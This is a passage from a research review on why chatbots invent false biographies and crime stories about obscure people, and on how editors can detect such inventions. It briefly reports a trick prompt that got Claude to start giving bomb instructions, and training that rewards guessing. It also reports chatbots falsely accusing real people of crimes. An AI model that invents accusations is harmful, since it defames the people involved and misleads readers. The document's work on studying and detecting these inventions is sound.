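and checked whether the right answer scored higher. Suppose a model gives "She is a dental technician" a probability of one in a million as an answer about Brellvik, and a false answer of the same length, such as "She was jailed for fraud", two in a million. The test counts this as an error. If ablation raises the first probability to three in a million and leaves the second unchanged, the test counts it as a success. Yet the model would write one of these two answers only five times in a million, and the test shows nothing about the rest. In the same way, ablation could eliminate most invented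 crimes in free writing without changing which of two given answers scores higher.

These were also small base models, without the post-training that teaches an assistant to decline. The tests did not measure how often a model would answer "I don't know" in its own words, and the replies were so short that one invented event had little room to lead to another. A better experiment would let an ablated assistant write freely about invented names and measure false claims as a share of all claims about the person. A raw count would fall if the model changed the subject, for example by explaining dental technology when asked about Brellvik.

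### A signal for known names

The evidence is better for a mechanism unrelated to stories. *Do I Know This Entity?* found features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that respond to whether a model can recall facts about a name. The researchers used basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. One feature is active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

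The researchers then changed these features in the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. It even declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature affected refusals less, but in one example the model then invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe.

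The features also affect the heads that retrieve facts. These heads normally give more weight to known names, but strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for known names. With little to retrieve from Brellvik's name, a model might rely on a genre prior instead.

The researchers found the known-name and unknown-name features in base models, but the same features also controlled refusals in assistants. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

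Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. The model answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown person called Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the known-answer features or suppressed the unknown-name features, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

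The refusal can also fail without any interference. According to Anthropic, the model may recognise a name but have no other information about the person, and the recognition can still suppress the refusal. Someone whose name appears on a few lists of election candidates might therefore be at greater risk of a false biography than someone whose name appears nowhere. If so, false biographies should be most common for slightly familiar names and rarer for famous or unknown ones. A genre prior alone would not produce this peak, because it would make false biographies most common for the least documented people, who leave the most room for invention.

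Like rewarded guessing, this mechanism doesn't explain what a model invents. The model said Batkin was a chess player, so a failed refusal doesn't have to produce a crime story.

### An early push to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer in ten open models. They used questions without a definite answer and questions whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Just before the model wrote its first token, they calculated

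margin = score of the most likely token that begins an answer − score of the most likely token that begins a refusal

The scores are logarithmic, so a margin of 3.25 in one example meant that the best opening for an answer was about 26 times as likely (e^3.25) as the best opening for a refusal. In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to answer if the margin was positive and refuse if it was negative. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

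A small share of attention heads and neuron layers, typically about 5%, had the most influence on whether the model answered or declined. Those that favoured answering tended to act earlier than those that favoured declining. Even when a model eventually declined, the signal to answer generally grew through the first 80% of the layers, and the signal to decline became strong only after that. When the signal to decline was too weak, the model answered.

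When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the components that favour declining, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but refusals of answerable ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate the unwarranted answers. Strengthening the components that favour answering eliminated almost all the unwarranted refusals.

This seems to conflict with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. However, the two studies used different models and methods, and companies may train their models to decline in different ways. Both studies found that a model can contain a signal against answering and still answer. This would be expected if training rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but neither study traced the behaviour to particular rewards. Nguyen and colleagues did not study questions about private people or examine what the unwarranted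 answers contained.

A model can still decline after it has started to answer. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a trick prompt led Claude to start giving instructions for a bomb. Features that promote grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and the model refused only once it could start a new one. Something similar might keep a model writing a false biography until the end of the first sentence. But ChatGPT's answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen had six sentences, and it didn't withdraw the accusation at any of the five breaks between them.

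### What the model has to work with

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, looked for where Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, gets the content of its answers about names it has no information about. The method subtracts the model's internal numbers for one prompt from those for a closely matched prompt, then lists the words that best match the difference. The subtraction largely cancels out what the prompts have in common. The table shows results for two real subjects and two invented ones.

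| Subject | What the model wrote | Words or fragments that emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Discovered polonium and radium | radio, radiation, radioactive |
| Helena Brandström (invented) | Discovered a new species of moth | Pieces of her name |
| Mount Cook | 3,724 metres | volcano, climbers, peaks |
| Mount Silverhorn (invented) | About 2,800 metres | 1100, 1200, 1300 |

The model seems to have retrieved knowledge about Mount Cook, but for Mount Silverhorn only typical mountain heights emerged, which would fit the sentence. The model was almost equally uncertain about the next token in both cases (an entropy of 2.14 for Cook and 2.36 for Silverhorn), so its uncertainty would not have revealed that Silverhorn's height was invented. Similarly, a sentence beginning "Oda Brellvik, arrested in 2011 for" might bring up typical offences but no information about her.

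Tuomi found no general sign of hallucination, but this does not contradict the evidence for an unknown-name feature, because the method detects only signals that correspond to words and can miss weak ones. Tuomi also built the prompts by hand and chose the most illustrative of several hundred readings, so the examples don't show how often the pattern holds.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) suggests that when a model knows a fact, its internal signs of truthfulness depend mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When it doesn't know the fact, they depend more on patterns in the answer itself. A false biography that reads like a competent crime report might therefore produce stronger internal signs of truthfulness than a clumsily written one, but this would have to be tested.

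A model can make false claims even when the prompt contains the correct facts. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models the necessary facts as graphs and tables. The models sometimes relied on what they had learned in training instead, and these errors were consistently associated with failures in the parts of the layers that contain neurons. This resembles overriding, except that the fact is in the prompt instead of the weights. It can also happen without a story, so ablating narrative features might not prevent it.

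### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

A model's representations of invented claims might also be hard to distinguish from its representations of facts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* examined this in 21 models, using statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Some statements came from well-known fiction, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names made up for the study, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

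In one experiment, the researchers put 100 statements from familiar fiction or 100 made-up statements in the prompt, then asked a model whether a real statement was true. They measured the share of true statements that the model accepted without the added text but not with it. Made-up statements generally caused more of these reversals than familiar fiction, and the share often exceeded 50%.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with either the fictional or the made-up statements counted as true. Again, the made-up statements generally caused it to misclassify more true statements than the fictional ones did, although the difference was clearest in the experiment with prompts. One interpretation is that models represent familiar fiction as a distinct category but have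 no equally stable representation of claims they have never encountered.

Claims about Brellvik would differ from most of these statements. "Norminsk is located in Jamoates" contains two meaningless names, while "Oda Brellvik went to prison in Bergen" makes an ordinary claim with only one unfamiliar name. A model might more readily treat the second as true. The study also measured how models judge statements they are given, not whether they produce false ones.

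### How the mechanisms could combine

A failed refusal and a story pattern are not competing explanations for the same step. For a person about whom the model has no facts, the probability of a false crime story can be written as

P(crime story) = P(answer) × P(story | answer) × P(crime | story)

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions about unknown people, tells a story in 10% of those answers, and includes a crime in half of those stories. It then produces one crime story per 100 questions. Halving the share of questions it answers would halve the number of crime stories, along with every other kind of invention. Switching off story features might reduce the share of answers that are stories from 10% to 2%, or one crime story per 500 questions. But the model would still answer 20% of the questions, mostly with mundane false claims.

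Researchers could test this directly, because Liu and colleagues and *Do I Know This Entity?* both studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoders from the same published collections. An experimenter could ask an assistant version about several hundred invented people under four conditions. If both mechanisms matter, the results should look like this:

| | Story features on | Story features off |
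|---|---|---|
| Normal known-name signal | Mostly refusals, with a few false stories | Mostly refusals, with a few dull inventions |
| Strengthened known-name signal | Many inventions, some of them stories | Many inventions, few of them stories |

If only the refusal matters, switching off the story features should change the style of the answers but not the share that contain crimes. The experiment would also show whether a story pattern makes refusals less likely, a possibility the formula does not rule out.

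Ignorance and crime news may be connected more directly. *Do I Know This Entity?* also describes a feature in an earlier Gemma assistant whose activity before an answer helps predict an error. Across a large collection of text, the feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. Three of the four published examples are about a fire, a shooting and an injured man whose condition the police described. Journalists often have to report what nobody knows yet, so a model could learn to associate uncertainty with this kind of news. But four examples are very few, and the words the feature promotes are about being unknown, not about crime. Strengthening the feature while the model writes biographies would show whether it makes police and victims appear more often.

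It is also unclear whether a model settles on its plot before writing it. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it started the line that ended with the word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. This finding qualifies Shanahan and colleagues' account of a chatbot that plays twenty questions without choosing a particular object in advance. A model might already represent a murder when it writes "tragic event", although planning one rhyme is much simpler than planning a biography. Researchers could test this by suppressing the concept of murder at that point. If the model still wrote that the father went to prison for murder, it had probably not settled on the crime in advance, or had represented it in some other way.

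A theatrical persona could also influence the plot. Earlier work found directions inside models that correspond to character traits and that researchers can use to steer a model, but a trait such as cheerfulness differs from a tendency to replace facts with drama. Kauvar's *Circuit Vignette* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when instructed to be a preschool student. It covers a single prompt that requests a role, whereas Holmen asked for neither a role nor a story.

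To test for a link between such a persona and overriding, an experimenter could derive a direction from the difference between dramatic and plain accounts of the same true events, then strengthen it while asking the model for a factual account of Marie Curie's death. If the model only described the sanatorium more colourfully, the direction would affect only style. Replacing her illness with an explosion would be evidence of overriding. The experimenter could also measure how much weight the fact-retrieving heads give to "Curie" in each case. If that weight dropped before the model wrote about an explosion, this would suggest that the dramatic style interfered with retrieving the fact. An unchanged weight would suggest that the model retrieved the fact and then wrote something else.

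## How to tell when a model has slipped into storytelling

An editor who receives a chatbot's biography of a stranger can examine the text, and can normally ask the question again or look up the claims. The editor usually can't switch off the model's story features or read its internal activity. Researchers have built automatic detectors that do each of the first three things, and others that work inside open models. They tested these detectors on false statements in general, and nobody seems to have measured how well any of them catches an invented crime.

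### Scoring how story-like a text is

The narrativity classifiers that Sui and colleagues trained distinguish stories from non-stories with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81 to 0.85. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen story higher than a randomly chosen non-story. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

An editor has a different task, which is to separate false text from true text. The means and standard deviations (a measure of spread) that Sui and colleagues published allow an estimate of how well narrativity does this. If the scores of false and true replies each follow a bell curve, then

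AUC ≈ Φ((m_F − m_T) / √(s_F² + s_T²))

Here m_F and m_T are the mean scores of false and true replies, s_F and s_T are their standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In FaithDial, the ratio is 0.102 / √(0.178² + 0.186²) = 0.40, which gives an AUC of about 0.65. In HaluEval, the ratio is 0.017 / 0.217 = 0.08, and the AUC is 0.53.

If an editor sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 10% of true replies, then on the same assumption it would catch about 22% of the false replies in FaithDial and about 7.5% in HaluEval. The HaluEval figure is lower than the 10% the editor would expect to catch by flagging a tenth of all replies at random. The true replies in HaluEval have more widely spread scores, so more of them end up at the very top.

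The classifier would probably raise a false alarm on a correct account of Jimmy Keene's life, since it includes a drug conviction, a suspected serial killer, a deal with the FBI and an early release. The false statement that he is serving life in Butner contains one event and almost no scene-setting, so it might well go unflagged. An invented diploma for Oda Brellvik would look like any other line on a staff page. If a newspaper ran the classifier on its own archive, many of the false alarms would come from accurate court reports.

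A correct answer to "Who is she?" rarely needs a closing lesson or a shocked community, so a detector for these narrower signs might do better, though it would still miss the diploma.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling, like Shanahan and colleagues' test, relies on the fact that invented details tend to change between attempts. It does not take style into account. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tried this on Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written about 238 subjects, mostly people. They generated 20 more passages about each subject and asked ChatGPT whether each one supported each sentence in the original. They then averaged the answers for each sentence, counting yes as 0 and no as 1.

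Annotators had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so random flagging would be right 73% of the time. With the best version of the method, 93% of flagged sentences contained errors, averaged over all thresholds. Finding completely invented sentences in passages that also contained some truth was harder, with an average of 53% compared with 30% for random flagging. Four extra passages worked almost as well as 20. But Manakul and colleagues avoided very obscure subjects, so their sample would not have included a private person like Brellvik.

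Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of answers instead of their wording. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. H is 0 if all answers mean the same thing. If five answers all differ, it is ln 5, or 1.61.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks with sentence-length answers, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the entropy over the questions. They tested this method on 150 claims about 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. It detected false claims better than asking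 GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true.

Splitting a crime story into claims shows where the method breaks down. Suppose a model answers "Who is Oda Brellvik?" five times, and each answer is an invention:

1. A court in Bergen convicted her of fraud in 2009.
2. A court in Tromsø convicted her of fraud in 2014.
3. A court in Oslo convicted her of manslaughter in 2011.
4. A court in Stavanger convicted her of fraud in 2017.
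5. A court in Bodø convicted her of arson in 2006.

| Question | Groups of answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| When was the conviction? | Five different years | 1.61 |
| What was the crime? | Fraud three times, manslaughter once, arson once | 0.95 |
| Does she have a criminal record? | Yes five times | 0 |

The year looks unreliable, and the specific crime somewhat less so. But the claim that she is a criminal gets the best possible score. An editor who deleted only the details that changed would keep the accusation, which is the part that came from the genre.

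### The same story every time

Semantic entropy is also zero when all five sampled answers about Marie Curie's birthplace are correct. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that the method rates a wrong answer as reliable whenever every sample repeats it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim to detect a model's systematic errors.

How often a model repeats an error depends on the model and on what counts as repetition. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its errors on a set of reading questions. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) counted an error as repeated if at least two of three answers agreed. By this looser standard, three small models repeated 59% to 77% of their errors, depending on the questions, and a fourth repeated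 16% to 30%.

In one example, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. If the model had little more than a Japanese name to go on, baseball was a sensible guess, and it would make the same guess every time. Strong expectations about the genre could lead a model to repeat "convicted of fraud" just as consistently.

Disagreement between a model's answers detected errors with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96 when the wrong answers varied, but 0.34 to 0.55 when they repeated. An AUC below 0.5 means that the answers agreed more when they were wrong than when they were right. Much of the gap results from the study's design, because Darshan and colleagues sorted the errors by agreement and then used agreement to detect them. With two other measures of disagreement, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but it remained in every model and dataset.

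Results for a more recent model are discouraging too. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven sets of tasks, usually sampling ten answers. Its AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Depending on the task, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong.

The 99% comes from summaries of financial texts, and the grouping method may partly explain it. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by an overall similarity score, without checking whether they implied each other. Two summaries that differ in a single figure can score as almost identical, and so can two biographies that differ only in whether Brellvik was the defendant or a witness. A version that uses the similarity scores directly, without grouping answers, had an AUC of 0.75 on the summaries, compared with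 0.49 for the standard version.

Pawar and colleagues also tested a score based on the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. It did better on GPT-5.4, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.81, but it can miss errors the model makes with confidence. Clichés are by nature likely continuations, so an invented "after a long illness" could easily look more certain than a correct but unusual cause of death.

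Asking a different model may expose some errors that the first model repeats. Of the 347 questions that two models in Darshan and colleagues' study both got wrong, there were 181 on which the first model repeated the same wrong answer while the second model's wrong answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17. However, models can agree more often than chance would predict about things that don't exist, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true.

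### Checking each claim against sources

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a claim-by-claim check that many later tests of biographies build on. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and split each text into statements with one piece of information each. Annotators then looked for support in Wikipedia. A biography's score is

score = number of supported claims / number of claims

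and a system's score is the average over the biographies it did not decline to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned in training text to 16% for the rarest. These are old systems. GPT-4o later scored above 90% in Zhao and colleagues' test, although their checker also accepted support from Google results.

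The score gives every claim the same weight. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims on average, so one with 34 correct claims and an invented murder would score 97%. An editor therefore needs the verdict on each claim, not the total. The score also doesn't count omissions, so a biography that mentions a trial but leaves out the acquittal could be rated perfect. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, has the same limitation.

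All 183 people had a Wikipedia page. For a private person, a checker may find nothing, and the verdict then depends on a rule its designers chose, usually a strict one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examined VeriScore, a newer checker that looks for each claim in ten web search results. VeriScore gives a true claim without support in those results the same label as a false one. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find obscure facts about politicians, instead instructs a checker to choose "likely_true" when the evidence is thin. The strict rule would reject both Brellvik's real job and her invented fraud, while the lenient rule might accept both.

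Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore with two human annotators on 300 claims. Where the annotators agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted had support, but so did 35% of those it rejected. A rejection is therefore a reason to keep looking. The result also depends on the source. When they checked the same biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points.

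A checker can also approve every claim in a biography that combines two people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* addresses this by having a model first sort the claims into groups that each seem to describe one person. The checker then verifies each group separately. If a text gave Brellvik both her own clinic and a namesake's conviction, the model might put the claims about the dental technician in one group and those about the fraudster in another.

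### Alarms inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. For the training labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for such details in long answers and marked the ones it found support for. At each token, the simplest probe calculates

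p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from a late layer of the model, w and b are values learned from the labels, and σ turns the result into a probability. The score for a name or date is the highest p among its tokens, because the error is often in one place, such as the last digits of a year.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. The probe caught 72% of the invented details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. It needs no extra answers or searches. Probes trained on one model also worked on text from others, typically with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. However, the labels contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted mistakes in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

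A false alarm rate of 10% is high for everyday use. Suppose a batch of biographies has 1,000 names and dates, 50 of them invented. The probe would flag 36 of the invented details and 95 correct ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

False accusations pose a harder problem, because they often connect real things in a false way. Keene and the prison in Butner both exist, but he isn't held there. The crimes that Copilot falsely attributed to Martin Bernklau were also real. Obeso and colleagues name such false relations as the main limitation of their approach. But their probes sometimes flagged a longer phrase, such as a made-up detail about a man's home in San Diego, so they might catch parts of a crime story even though they weren't designed to.

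Probes can help with errors a model repeats. In 2025, Simhi and colleagues found that existing methods did disproportionately badly on errors a model made with high certainty even though it had the right fact. A probe trained on such cases did 1% to 5% better.

Darshan and colleagues later tested an internal signal in two diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill in the text over many steps. One of them, LLaDA, had an average confidence of about 95% whether its answers were right or wrong. But a classifier that used the timing of each decision, and how confidence changed around it, had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. Repeated errors were still harder to catch than errors that varied, and the result may not apply to models that write one token after another.

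### What the remedies cost

There is good evidence that web search helps when the person has a public record. In the study by Min and colleagues, Perplexity AI did better than ChatGPT, although the two systems differed in other ways, and its score for the least mentioned people was still only half its score for the most mentioned. Min and colleagues also examined 30 unsupported claims and found that 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. A system can evidently get a fact wrong even when the right page is available, as Google's did with Keene.

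Asking a chatbot for sources helps only if somebody opens them. Min and colleagues found little relation between Perplexity AI's citations and its accuracy, and the articles cited against Robby Starbuck allegedly never existed. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 560 people in the United States rate the accuracy of true and false AI answers. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three search results for each question, and a third searched for themselves. Both groups with search results trusted the false answers less than the first group did, but only those who searched for themselves also trusted the true answers more. The questions were about general topics, though, and a search for a private person may find nothing or find someone else with the same name.

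A plain format makes text less like a story. When Liu and colleagues asked for an explanation instead of a story about the same topic, the average agency rating fell from 3.8 to 2.2 in Gemma and from 4.1 to 1.8 in Llama. They did not measure whether the explanations were more accurate. A list of jobs and dates leaves little room for a villain, but it also removes the closing lesson and other clues that might make an editor suspicious. Simhi and colleagues found that telling models to be truthful isn't enough to ensure accuracy either, even for facts the models knew.

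Simhi and colleagues also adjusted the models' internal numbers in the direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts a model had learned, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on facts it hadn't learned, which make up most of a biography of a little-known person.

Training models for accuracy has so far improved them less than the inventors of the methods reported. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five training methods and tested them on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Apart from a small gain on biographies and an apparent gain that was an artefact of very short answers, none made the model significantly more accurate. But the methods did change how often it declined to answer. The table shows the results on 1,000 difficult factual questions for the original model and three of the trained versions.

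| Version | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Correct share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 812 | 34 | 154 | 18% |
| FLAME | 851 | 32 | 117 | 21% |
| FactGRPO | 414 | 52 | 534 | 9% |
| FAITH | 0 | 49 | 951 | 5% |

Compared with the original model, FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct ones. It had not learned anything new but left more questions unanswered. FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones. That is a very bad trade-off for questions about strangers, where a wrong answer might be an accusation.

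The more a model knows, the more correct answers it loses by declining to answer. Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B whenever it seemed to be inventing something. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, a larger share of its answers were right, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones.

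It makes sense for a model to decline questions about unfamiliar names more readily than questions about familiar ones. Losing half of the correct answers would be unacceptable for Marie Curie, but there is much less to lose for obscure people. For the rarest people in the study by Min and colleagues, refusing would have withheld about 16 supported claims by ChatGPT for every 84 unsupported ones it avoided. Even these people had Wikipedia pages, and the case for refusing should be stronger for someone without one. The known-name signals inside models could help with this, though not reliably.

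### A checking procedure for an editor

The following procedure combines these methods for an editor checking a chatbot's account of a named person. Signs of storytelling indicate how urgently the editor should check a claim, but not whether it is true.

1. Save the full answer with the question, the earlier messages in the chat, the date, the name of the system and any links. Someone may need to reconstruct how the answer came about.
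2. Mark every claim that could harm the person, however dull the wording. Then mark the story signs, such as a twist, a motive, a grieving relative or a closing lesson. Check harmful claims near these signs first, but check the others too, because "dismissed in 2016 for stealing from patients" is as damaging as a full crime report.
3. Open each link. Confirm that the page exists, that it contains the claim, and that it is about the right person, using age, town and occupation. If a name appears in a court report, find out whether it belongs to the defendant, a witness, a lawyer or the journalist.
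4. Look for evidence that doesn't come from a chatbot, such as court records, newspaper archives or an employer. Record each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. "Not found" does not mean false, but the claim has no basis for publication yet.
5. If the origin of a claim is still unclear, ask a neutral question in at least five new chats and vary the wording. Do not mention a crime. Details that keep changing are probably inventions. A detail that stays the same could be a fact, a namesake's history or a cliché.
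6. To look for a cliché, ask the same question about several invented names that suggest the same country and sex. If they receive similar convictions, the model is probably following a pattern. This says nothing about whether the real person has a conviction, so it cannot replace the court records.
7. Ask the person for a response before publishing any serious accusation, and show them the evidence from step 4 instead of the chatbot's answer.
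8. Publish only what the independent evidence supports. If a conviction has no support, remove the whole accusation, not just the doubtful year or town. If the records confirm it, as they would confirm Keene's guilty plea, keep it even if it reads like a thriller.
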